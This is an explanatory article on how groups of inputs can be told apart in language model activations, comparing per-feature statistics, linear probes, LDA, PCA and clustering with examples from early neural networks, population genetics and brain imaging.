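# Detecting group structure in language model activations beyond per-feature statistics

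## What does it mean for a group to show up in a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers study activations to find out what information a model carries about its input, such as whether a sentence is in French or English. A group is a set of inputs that share a property of this kind. Loosely speaking, a group shows up in the activations if its members produce activations that differ systematically from those of other inputs.

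Saying that a group "shows up" in a model's activations can mean several things, and a set of activations can meet one of these conditions but not another. The usual difficulty is that a difference between groups may be spread so thinly over thousands of numbers that it can't be detected in any single one.

### One sentence inside a model

The open-weight model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, or stages of processing, and after each layer it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, according to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a technical report on tools for inspecting the Qwen models. Each list is one activation. If the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." comes to seven tokens, counting the full stop, one pass through the model produces 7 × 36 = 252 activations, or a little over a million numbers. One of these activations is the list at "France" after layer 20.

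Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe how such a list comes about. The model starts from a stored list for the token, and every layer then adds two further lists to it:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. So the activation at "France" contains information about the word itself and some about "The capital of" before it, and it would be different in "She flew home from France".

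Each entry in the list is a coordinate. Inside the MLP, a nonlinear function acts on every coordinate separately (it may, for example, set negative values to zero), which gives a reason to hope that each of these coordinates, called neurons, stands for something. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation singles out the coordinates, and information can lie along any direction. Even neurons are often hard to interpret, because many respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

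A direction is a set of 4,096 weights, one for each coordinate of the activation. The sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, is called the projection, and it measures how far the activation lies along that direction. One way to get a useful direction with little compute is to average the activations for many sentences about France, do the same for sentences about Spain, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the difference-of-means direction.

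A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team trained SAEs on every layer with about 65,000 latents each, or sixteen for every coordinate of the activation. Each SAE uses only the 50 or 100 strongest latents for any one activation. Some latents have a plain meaning. In one of the team's examples, a Qwen3 model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the latents by strength and found a Chinese-language latent near the top. After it suppressed that latent, the Chinese disappeared.

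Coordinates, projections and latents are all features in the statistician's sense of a single number read from an activation. Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Per-feature statistics can be computed for any feature in the wider sense.

### Typical difference, assignment and clumping

Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 sentences about France and 1,000 about Spain and records the activation after a fixed layer at the last token of each sentence. Saying that the two groups "show up" in these activations could mean three things.

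It could mean that the groups differ on a typical feature. To check, the analyst compares the gap between the group means with the spread inside the groups, one feature at a time. If the gap is *d* standard deviations and the groups are of equal size and spread, the between-group share of variance is *d*²/(*d*² + 4). A gap of 0.2 gives a share of about 1%, and if the values follow a bell curve, a guess from that feature alone will be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But groups can be easy to tell apart even when a typical feature doesn't differ between them. The Chinese-language latent would be enough to distinguish the languages even if almost all of the other latents were useless for it.

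It could also mean that a rule can assign a new sentence to its group using all 4,096 coordinates together. The usual rule is a linear probe, which learns one weight per coordinate from labelled examples and then compares the weighted sum with a threshold. The test is the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. A probe can be accurate even if each coordinate is only weakly related to the group, because it combines many of them.

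It could also mean that the activations form clumps, dense patches with emptier space between them, which an algorithm could find without seeing the labels. This is hard to confirm because most clustering algorithms return clusters whatever the data look like. The popular k-means method, when set to find two clusters, will split even a featureless cloud of points in two.

A two-feature example shows how these answers can disagree. Suppose we plot one feature against the other, with a red dot for each France sentence and a blue dot for each Spain sentence. The red dots form a long, thin streak that rises diagonally from left to right, and the blue dots form a parallel streak just below it. Each streak has a standard deviation of 5 along its length and 0.25 across it, and the centre lines are 2 apart. On either axis alone, the colours overlap almost completely. Their means differ by 0.4 standard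 deviations, so guessing the colour from one feature is right about 58% of the time. A diagonal line between the streaks puts practically every dot on the correct side. The streaks are also two visible clusters, but k-means would miss them. It places cluster centres (centroids) to keep the dots close to them, and because most of the distance here is along the streaks, it would cut both streaks across the middle and put half of each colour in each cluster.

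If the dots form one round cloud instead of streaks, with red dots on one side of a slanted line and blue on the other, a probe can separate the colours perfectly even though there are no clumps to find. With two axes, the group means would differ noticeably on each. In 4,096 dimensions, with the boundary tilted equally against every axis, they differ by only 0.025 standard deviations per coordinate. Properties that come in degrees might well look like this. For example, an analyst can split texts into those about events before and after 1900, even though the dates are continuous across that cutoff.

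Clumps can also be real but unrelated to the labels. For example, there might be two clumps far apart, each an even mixture of red and blue. If one contained long sentences and the other short ones, an analyst who found them would have learned nothing about France and Spain.

### NETtalk and "Finding structure in time"

Researchers were interested in whole patterns of activity long before large language models existed. According to Barez and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations, in which many units together encode a concept. Researchers still needed a practical way to read these representations.

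An early answer came from NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. It took in seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. Its layer of 80 hidden units, between the input and output, is the counterpart of a language model's neurons. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, first inspected the units by eye. They found one that responded only to vowels, but most units took part in more than one regularity, so they analyzed the layer as a whole. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then ran a hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar lists first, then the most similar clusters, until they all form one tree. (Stephen Hanson suggested this method, according to Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters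 in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*.) The top branches of the tree separated vowels from consonants completely.

Because of the vowel unit, this particular split could have been found without clustering. Sejnowski and Rosenberg got a more telling result when they repeated the analysis across three networks with different random starting weights. The trained networks had entirely different weights, and nobody could match a unit in one network to a unit with the same job in another, but the trees agreed apart from some details. The grouping was therefore more stable across the trained networks than the individual units were.

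The lower branches call for more caution. In the 79-list analysis, vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, averaged over 48 speech sounds instead, using a version of the network that coded letters and sounds differently. The result was nearly the reverse, with vowels grouped by tongue position and consonants mostly by the letter that usually spells them. The two analyses differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered, but the choice of what to average is an obvious candidate. Rosenberg also checked the dictionary and found that English spells similar vowels with similar letters, so much of the tongue-position map was present in the spelling before the network learned anything.

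Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied the method to a network that predicted words, a distant ancestor of today's language models. At each step, this recurrent network received the current word and a copy of its own 150 hidden units from the previous step. Elman generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and trained the network to predict the next word. He encoded each word as a string of zeros with a single one in its own position, so the inputs for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash".

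After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden activations, more than 27,000 lists of 150 numbers. He averaged the lists for each word across all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree split first into verbs and nouns. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animates into humans and animals. Among the inanimates, foods and breakable things formed their own branches. These categories were implicit in which words follow which, although the network was never given them.

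The hidden units depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so averages over contexts would be similar within a category even if the network had learned nothing. Elman noted this problem in a footnote, crediting Tony Plate, and addressed it by clustering each occurrence separately, without averaging. He reported that this produced the same tree and that no occurrence of a word landed on another word's branch, though the full tree was too large to print. In a further test, he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network with no further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman interpreted this as the network applying what it had learned to a new word, but it also confirms Plate's concern about how much of a word's position comes from its surroundings.

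Kolen raised a related objection. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had clustered the hidden activations of a network that learned strings from a small artificial grammar, and took the clusters as a sign of what it had encoded about the path through each string. Kolen fed strings from the same grammar to an untrained recurrent network with random weights, and its states also clustered, by the last two symbols. This happens because each input symbol maps all possible states into a small region of its own, so strings with the same recent symbols produce nearby states.

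Kolen's argument accounts for clusters of recent symbols but does less to explain clusters of nouns. Makula (2007) compared Elman-type networks before and after training on sentence-like material, and found that the clusters initially follow the most recent individual words and that training rearranges them by word category and grammatical subcategory. On that evidence, Elman's main result holds up, but a tree from a trained network means little unless it is compared with one from an untrained network.

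### What a feature-by-feature search can miss

Elman thought that the activity of a single unit might mean nothing in isolation and that only the whole pattern had meaning. Much current practice still examines features one at a time. The Qwen Team describe two common ways to find a useful SAE latent. In the contrastive method, an analyst runs two sets of examples through the model and keeps the latents whose average strength differs most between the sets. In the automatic method, a language model reads the texts on which one latent is strong and writes a short description of that latent.

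Both work well when a single latent distinguishes the groups, as with the stray Chinese. On the two diagonal streaks, the contrastive method would find two features, each with a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which are easy to overlook among tens of thousands of others. The analyst might then conclude that the model does not distinguish the two kinds of input, even though a weighted sum of the same two features separates them almost without error. If the inputs are dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, the analyst may give up on building a monitor when a simple probe could have worked.

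## Why can many weak features separate groups that no single feature separates?

The best-known dispute on this question took place in human genetics. In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, Lewontin (1972) estimated how much human genetic diversity lies within groups and how much between them. He took published data on 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, and compared the diversity within the average population with the diversity of the whole species. On average, 85.4% of the diversity lay within populations, 8.3% between populations that he assigned to the same race, and 6.3% between the seven racial groups he used. Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

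Lewontin measured diversity with Shannon's entropy. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022) explains this measure in terms of the length of a message reporting which variant of a gene a person carries. If the receiver already knows the person's population, the message can be only 14.6% shorter on average, or 6.3% shorter if the receiver knows just the person's race. Both figures are per-feature statistics, computed for one gene at a time and then averaged.

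Later work gives similar numbers. Winther (2022), in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, found arithmetical errors for every gene, but the corrected shares are 86%, 7% and 7%. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, list later studies with far more data. One of them covered 938 people at 642,690 sites in the genome and found 88.9% of the variance within populations.

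Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted Lewontin's figure that about 85% of human genetic variance is within populations. He objected to drawing conclusions about classification from it, because analyzing one gene at a time can't show how much information the genes carry together. In his example, a gene has two forms, plus and minus, and 30% of individuals in one population carry the plus form, compared with 70% in another. For this gene, 84% of the variance is within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure, and guessing an individual's population from the gene will be wrong 30% of the time.

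Counting an individual's plus forms across many such genes separates the populations far better than any one gene does, provided the genes are independent of one another within each population. With 20 genes, assigning everyone with more than ten plus forms to the second population and everyone with fewer to the first is wrong about 3% of the time (splitting ties evenly). With 100 genes, the average count is 30 in one population and 70 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4.6 in both, and the same rule with a cutoff of 50 is wrong fewer than twice in 100,000 cases. The within-population share is still 84% for every gene. The gap between the average counts grows by 0.4 with each added gene, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of genes, because chance variations partly cancel.

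Edwards described the information as hidden in the correlations among genes. In his example, the genes are uncorrelated within each population but become correlated when an analyst pools the two. An individual with the plus form of one gene is more likely to come from the second population, and therefore more likely to have the plus form of any other gene. This gives every pair of genes a correlation of 0.16. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions along which many features vary together, so its first component is close to the count of plus forms.

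The analyst doesn't need to know which form is more common in which population. In a second version, Edwards swapped plus and minus at random for each gene, which makes the count useless, and instead looked at how many genes match between two individuals. With 100 genes, two members of the same population match at 58 on average and members of different populations at 42, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A clustering algorithm could recover the groups from these matches without labels.

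### Two questions with two correct answers

Novembre argues that Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions. Lewontin asked how much a racial label reveals about a typical gene, and the answer is very little. Edwards asked whether an individual's population can be identified from all the genes together, and it can. Geneticists had already studied much of this in the 1970s, when Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse combined genes to assign Amazonian individuals to villages or clusters of villages.

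In *Genetic Similarities Within and Between Human Populations* (2007), Witherspoon, Wooding and colleagues measured how often two people from different populations are genetically more similar than two people from the same population. Novembre reports that, in the same data, this happened about 20% of the time with 100 sites in the genome and never with many thousands. In Edwards's idealised example, the figure at 100 genes would be about 1%, so real data need more genes than the example suggests. Comparing two individuals is also noisier than comparing one individual with a group average, so people can be assigned to groups accurately even when many pairwise comparisons are misleading.

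The ability to assign people to populations doesn't mean the old racial typology was right. Shen and Feldman point out that the typology assumed large group differences in a few visible traits, such as skin colour, were typical of the whole genome, which Lewontin's result contradicts. Assignment also works for groups that nobody regards as races. For example, one study they cite divided 2,039 British people into 17 subgroups by ancestry. Accurate assignment therefore shows that groups differ in some way, but not that they differ much on a typical feature or that the labels mark the most natural division. The same is true of an accurate probe on a language model's activations.

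### From single voxels to patterns in brain imaging

Brain imaging went through a similar change. A functional MRI scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. The traditional analysis tested each voxel separately, for example to see whether it was more active when a volunteer saw a face than a house. According to *MVPA-Light* (Treder, 2020), James Haxby and colleagues popularised training a classifier on many voxels at once. Treder says this is more sensitive than single-voxel tests, which may miss an effect but show exactly where it is when they find it, whereas a classifier makes it hard to locate. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, 2017) describes a prominent explanation for the classifiers' success. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to the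 same line orientation sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide, while a voxel is a couple of millimetres across. Each voxel therefore covers a mixture of columns, with a slight excess of some orientation by chance, and a classifier can combine these slight biases. Other researchers attribute at least some of the success to larger-scale patterns across the visual cortex.

### The arithmetic for independent features

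The same reasoning applies to activations with *d* coordinates. Suppose that within each group, the coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the group means differ by δ on every coordinate, after flipping the sign of any coordinate where the difference is negative. By the formula given earlier, the between-group share of variance on each coordinate is then δ²/(δ² + 4).

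Adding up all the coordinates gives a total whose group means differ by *d*δ and whose standard deviation is √*d*. Measured in standard deviations, the groups are now this far apart:

separation = *d*δ / √*d* = δ√*d*

If the values follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, the best possible rule compares the total with the midpoint between the groups. It fails when a case strays from its own group mean by more than half the separation, in the direction of the other group:

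lowest possible error = Φ(−δ√*d* / 2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The error depends on the number of coordinates, but the share of variance does not. A tiny share per feature therefore does not limit how well the features together can separate the groups.

Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so √*d* is 64. If δ is 0.1, the between-group share is 0.25% and a guess from one coordinate is right 52% of the time. Across all the coordinates, the separation is 6.4 standard deviations and the lowest possible error is 0.07%, or about one case in 1,500.

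### What 400 examples can teach

That error applies to an analyst who already knows how the groups differ. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the differences, say from 200 examples of each group. On any one coordinate, the gap between the two sample means has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1, as large as the true difference. The expected t-statistic is 1, well below the 2 or so that researchers usually require.

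About 17% of the coordinates (roughly 700) would pass that test anyway, compared with 5% (about 205) if the groups did not differ. From that count, an analyst could tell that the groups differ, but not which of the 700 coordinates to trust. With a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 4,096 tests, only one or two coordinates would pass, and a rule based on two coordinates is wrong 47% of the time. The analyst would need about 3,800 examples per group to give a typical coordinate a 50% chance of passing the corrected test.

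A difference-of-means probe does much better with the same 400 examples. It uses all 4,096 estimated gaps as weights, however unreliable each one is. The errors in the weights are random and mostly cancel when the probe adds up the coordinates of a new activation, while the true differences accumulate. If *t* is the expected t-statistic of a single coordinate, the estimation errors multiply the separation by *t*/√(1 + *t*²). With *t* = 1, the separation falls from 6.4 to about 4.5, and the probe misclassifies about 1.2% of new cases.

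PCA does nearly as well without the labels. Splitting the activations by the sign of the first principal component puts about 1.6% of them in the wrong group. This works because pooling the groups gives every pair of coordinates a correlation of about 0.0025. One such correlation would be undetectable in 400 examples, but there are more than eight million pairs, and their correlations all fit a single direction.

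Without labels, however, PCA can find the groups only if the difference between them is large enough. When there are many more coordinates than examples, some directions appear to have high variance by chance. In 400 examples of pure noise, the most variable direction would appear to have nearly 18 times the variance of a single coordinate. The first component picks out the group difference only if *d*(δ/2)², the squared length of half the difference between the group means, exceeds √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the total number of examples. At δ = 0.1, these values are 10.2 and 3.2. At δ = 0.05, the first value is only 2.6, so the first component is essentially unrelated to the groups, and PCA would need about 625 examples to begin to find them. Patterson, Price and Reich described the same threshold for genetic data in 2006, where a difference just below it is essentially undetectable and one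 slightly above it is easy to find.

| 4,096 coordinates, 200 examples per group | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group share of variance, per coordinate | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| Error using one coordinate | 48% | 49% |
| Lowest possible error using all coordinates | 0.07% | 5.5% |
| Expected t-statistic per coordinate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error of a difference-of-means probe | 1.2% | 24% |
| Error of the sign of the first principal component | 1.6% | about 50% |

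In the right-hand column, a probe trained on labelled examples correctly classifies about three out of four examples from groups that PCA cannot find in the same activations. Failing to find clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model does not distinguish two kinds of input.

All of these figures depend on the choice of axes. If an analyst rotates the axes so that one lies along the line between the group means, the entire difference between the means appears in that one coordinate.

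### When the features share noise

The calculation also assumes that coordinates vary independently within each group, and it is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose that something unrelated to the groups, such as the formality of the text, shifts the coordinates in the same pattern as the group difference, so that coordinates that are higher for France sentences also tend to be higher for formal sentences, and likewise for lower ones. Suppose also that this shared influence gives every pair of coordinates a correlation of only 0.01 within each group, after the sign flips.

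If the noise in every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.01, the shared part of the noise doesn't cancel when the coordinates are added up. The variance of the total is then *d*(1 + 0.01(*d* − 1)), which for 4,096 coordinates is about 42 times its value under independent noise. At δ = 0.1, the separation falls from 6.4 to 0.99, and the lowest possible error rises from 0.07% to about 31%. Adding more coordinates would hardly help, because the separation stays below δ/√0.01 = 1, so the error can't fall below 30.9%. The analyst would also struggle to notice the problem by checking pairs of coordinates, because the standard error of a correlation estimated from 400 examples is 0.05, five times the correlation itself.

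Shared noise does no harm if its pattern differs from that of the group difference. Suppose the noise raises all the coordinates together, while the group difference raises half of them and lowers the other half. A rule that subtracts one half from the other cancels the shared noise, and the lowest possible error is again about 0.07%. In other cases, correlation makes the groups separable. The two diagonal streaks described earlier differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of two features. If those features were independent, the best rule would be wrong 39% of the time. With the correlation, the best rule is almost never wrong, because the features rise and fall together within each group while the groups differ in opposite directions on the two features.

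Bejjanki and colleagues looked for this effect in brain scans. Theory about neurons had predicted that correlated noise would hurt decoding when the neurons it links have the same preference and could help when their preferences differ. They took scans from an earlier study of attention, in which 17 people looked at faces and scenes, and classed voxels in one region as preferring faces or scenes. They then used separate scans at rest to calculate how strongly each voxel's fluctuations correlated with those of voxels with the opposite preference. A classifier that used the 1% of voxels with the highest correlations was more accurate than one that used the lowest 1%, and accuracy rose steadily in between.

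This does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the highly correlated voxels also tended to have stronger preferences, which would help a classifier anyway. In the study's simulations, which varied noise correlation and preference strength separately, correlated noise helped as long as the voxels carried some signal. The real scans are consistent with the theory, but the simulations are clearer evidence for it.

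### Groups that differ only in how features vary together

The groups discussed so far have slightly different means, but groups can be distinguishable even when every feature has the same distribution in each. For example, two features might each follow a standard normal distribution in both groups, but have a correlation of +0.9 in the first group and −0.9 in the second. No statistic computed from one feature at a time can distinguish these groups, even with unlimited data. Their means are also equal, so there is no difference-of-means direction.

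The product of the two coordinates distinguishes the groups because it is usually positive in the first, where the values tend to have the same sign, and usually negative in the second, where they tend to have opposite signs. The probability that two normally distributed variables with correlation *r* share a sign is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 0.856 for *r* = 0.9. Assigning cases by the sign of the product is therefore right about 86% of the time, and no other rule does better when the groups are equally large.

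Weak evidence of this kind accumulates as well. If the 4,096 coordinates form 2,048 separate pairs, each with a correlation of +0.05 in one group and −0.05 in the other, the sign of the sum of the products of the pairs would indicate the wrong group only about 1.2% of the time. But the analyst would have to know which coordinates belong together, and there are 8.4 million possible pairs. Finding the right ones is much harder than estimating 4,096 differences between means, so the choice of method matters more.

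### Rare and weak features

In these examples every feature carries a little information. Often most features carry none, and an analyst might then try to find the useful ones before clustering. Jin, Ke and Wang (2015), in *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, *s* of the *d* features are useful. The group means on a useful feature are +τ and −τ, so τ is half of δ, and every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst wants to recover the groups from *n* unlabeled examples, where *n* is much smaller than *d*.

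Without labels, the analyst can't compute a t-statistic and has to screen features by their variance. A useless feature has a variance of 1, and a useful one has a variance of 1 + τ². A variance estimated from *n* examples has a standard error of about √(2/*n*), so screening works only if τ² is larger than roughly 1/√*n*. For 400 examples, this requires a δ of about 0.45.

Jin and colleagues plotted the possible cases on a map they call a phase diagram, with the rarity of useful features on one axis and their weakness on the other. It has a region where analysts can cluster successfully and one where they can't. The boundary depends on how many features are useful:

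| Useful features (*s*) | With *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 400 | Smallest τ at which a fast method works | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than √*n* | Under 20 | 1/√*s* | Screen, then PCA |
| √*n* to √*d* | 20 to 64 | 1/*n*^(1/4) | Screen, then PCA |
| √*d* to √(*nd*) | 64 to 1,280 | (*d*/(*ns*²))^(1/4) | PCA on all features |
| More than √(*nd*), mixed signs | Over 1,280 | (*d*/(*ns*²))^(1/4) | PCA on all features |

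These rates apply to very large data sets and omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are only a rough guide to any particular case. If all the differences have the same sign, the case in the last row becomes easier because the analyst can add up the features, and τ only has to exceed √*d*/*s*. An analyst of activations would rarely know the signs in advance.

In the last two rows, PCA can recover the groups at values of τ too small for screening to find the useful features. For instance, suppose that half of the 4,096 coordinates are useful, with a δ of 0.14. Each useful coordinate has a variance of 1.005, and with 400 examples the standard error of the variance estimate is 0.07, so the analyst can't realistically tell the useful half from the useless half. The first principal component would still put fewer than 2% of the examples in the wrong group. PCA succeeds because it combines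 the features without first deciding which of them matter.

Screening is essential when the useful features are few and strong. Suppose only six coordinates are useful, each with a δ of 1.4. PCA on all 4,096 would miss the groups because the chance variation in the other 4,090 is too large. But the six have variances of about 1.5, so screening would probably find nearly all of them, and PCA on the coordinates that pass would be wrong about 4% of the time. Clustering can still be poor even when screening finds the useful features. If there were only one such coordinate, screening would probably find it, but the best rule based on it would be wrong 24% of the time.

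In the region of impossibility, no method can assign most examples correctly, for one of two reasons. The useful features may hold too little information even for someone who knows exactly which they are. With 100 useful coordinates and a δ of 0.1, for example, the lowest possible error is 31%. Or they may hold enough information, but *n* unlabelled examples are too few to learn how to combine them. The case of δ = 0.05 on all 4,096 coordinates is close to this, because the lowest possible error is only 5.5% but PCA cannot find the groups.

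In a zone between the two regions, clustering is possible in principle but seems impractical. The only method Jin and colleagues prove to work there compares every possible set of *N* features, which would take far too long for thousands of features. They give reasons to believe no fast method exists for part of this zone, and conjecture the same for the rest.

The results extend to correlated noise only if the noise is not much stronger in some directions than in others. The shared correlation of 0.01 violates this condition because it makes the noise along one direction about 42 times as large as in a single coordinate, and this ratio grows with the number of coordinates.

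### Influential-features PCA on gene data

The first two rows of the table use a simple form of influential-features PCA. *Influential Features PCA for High Dimensional Clustering* (Jin and Wang, 2014) presents this method for measurements of gene activity. Genes naturally differ in variance, so a gene with high variance may not help separate the groups. Jin and Wang therefore rescale every gene to the same variance and look at the shape of its distribution. A mixture of two groups departs from a bell curve, and they measure how far with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. They keep the genes with the highest scores, run PCA on those alone, and apply k-means to the leading components.

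Jin and Wang tested PCA on data from 181 lung cancer patients with two types of tumour and 12,533 measured genes. PCA on all the genes put 22 patients in the wrong group. Using only the best 484 genes reduced this to 4 errors, but using the best 63 gave 38. The cutoff is therefore critical, and an analyst without labels can't tell which one gives the fewest errors. Jin and Wang propose an automatic rule for choosing it, which selected 251 genes here, close to a cutoff that gave 5 errors.

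Jin and colleagues report an even larger improvement for 72 leukaemia patients, 47 with one type of the disease and 25 with the other. Their method made one error at its best cutoffs, while ordinary k-means made 20. Putting every patient in the larger group would have produced 25 errors, so k-means did only slightly better than not separating the patients at all. The best results came from keeping between about 1,800 and 2,500 of the 3,571 genes. In this data set, screening worked by removing some of the noise rather than by isolating a few decisive genes.

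Chen, Jin and Ke (2023), in *Subject clustering by IF-PCA and several recent methods*, later compared the method with newer alternatives. On eight data sets of gene activity in single cells, it did slightly better than SC3 and clearly better than Seurat, two popular programs for such data. They also replaced PCA with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can compress data nonlinearly. This did no better on about half of ten earlier gene data sets and much worse on the others. Jin is an author of all three papers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

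## Which methods detect which kind of group difference?

Which method to use depends on whether the analyst has labels and on whether the groups differ in their means, in how their features vary together, or in some less regular way. An analyst with labels can test whether two known groups differ or train a probe to tell them apart, but an analyst without labels has to find the groups first.

### How linear probes choose their weights

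A linear probe gives an activation x the score wᵀx, where w is its list of weights. As Treder points out, linear classifiers differ only in how they arrive at the weights and the threshold. The simplest choice of weights is the difference-of-means direction:

w = μ₁ − μ₂

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the group means, and the threshold is usually halfway between their scores. If the examples come in pairs, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, the subtraction also cancels whatever the two answers share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

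These weights don't account for noise. Suppose that in the earlier two-streak example, the blue streak also slides 2 units backwards along its length. The group means now have the same horizontal coordinate, so the difference of means points straight up and gives the horizontal feature no weight. This probe is wrong 34% of the time, although a diagonal line still separates the colours almost perfectly.

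Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds that line by correcting for the noise:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

C is the within-group covariance, and multiplying by its inverse is the many-dimensional version of dividing by a variance. If the features are independent, LDA divides each feature's gap by that feature's variance. If they are correlated, it also gives less weight to directions with large shared noise. The variance along the streaks is 400 times the variance across them, so a gap along the streaks gets 1/400 of the weight of an equal gap across them. LDA's error rate is then about 3 in 100,000.

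The same correction turns ordinary distance into Mahalanobis distance, *D*:

*D*² = (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from a group mean in standard deviations of the noise. In the example, 2 units along a streak count as 0.4, and 2 units across it count as 8. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, explains that LDA assigns each case to the group whose mean is closest in Mahalanobis distance, with an adjustment if one group is more common. No rule classifies more accurately on average if both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance.

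Logistic regression doesn't need that assumption. It models the probability of belonging to group 1 directly:

P(group 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b)))

Logistic regression searches for the weights w and the offset b that minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))) over the training examples, where y is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2. An example far on the correct side adds almost nothing to this sum, so borderline and misclassified examples have the most influence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can therefore separate groups better than the difference of means, which depends only on the two centres. But when there are more coordinates than examples, many sets of weights will usually fit the training labels perfectly, so analysts add a penalty on large weights.

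### Whether the covariance is worth estimating

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared the three approaches on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model conflicting instructions, for example a system prompt that required one output format and a user message that required another. They trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected direction.

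A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the wording of the prompts reached 0.80, so an analyst who tried only the difference of means might have concluded that the activations added almost nothing. Each probe's score comes from its own best layer, so the formula may not explain the whole gap. The difference of means and the covariance-corrected direction were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.02. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that its direction is the only one along which the groups differ.

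The correction doesn't always help. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared probes on medical questions written in several styles. The difference of means averaged an AUROC of 0.724, and logistic regression averaged 0.721. On note-style text, the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

One reason to prefer the simpler method is the cost of estimating a covariance. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) counts *d*(*d* + 1)/2 free parameters in the covariance of *d* features, which is 8.4 million for the 4,096 coordinates of Qwen3-8B. With only a few hundred examples, the estimate is mostly noise, and inverting it magnifies the errors. A common remedy, called shrinkage, blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

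C(λ) = (1 − λ)C + λ*s*I

Here *s* is the average variance of a coordinate. At λ = 0 this is ordinary LDA, and at λ = 1 it is the difference of means, so a larger λ means relying less on the estimated correlations. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to flag user requests that fit none of a system's known categories. With five examples per category, shrinkage improved results on every data set, but with 1,500 examples for 768 coordinates, the uncorrected estimate did about as well.

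Naive Bayes ignores correlations between features. In its usual form, it fits a separate bell curve to each feature. Treder tested it on recordings from 306 magnetic sensors around the head, with about 590 trials per person. LDA and logistic regression peaked at about 75% accuracy, and naive Bayes did worse.

### When the group means coincide

When the group means are equal, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, however much data it is trained on. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves this and its converse for every loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss at an average of predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

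If groups have equal means, some constant guess does at least as well as any given linear predictor. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for that example's group can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group mean. These averages are the same when the means are equal, so the replacement is a constant guess.

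Conversely, suppose the means differ and a logistic regression starts from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is then −*p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₂), where *p* is the share of examples in group 1, so a small step along the difference of means lowers the loss.

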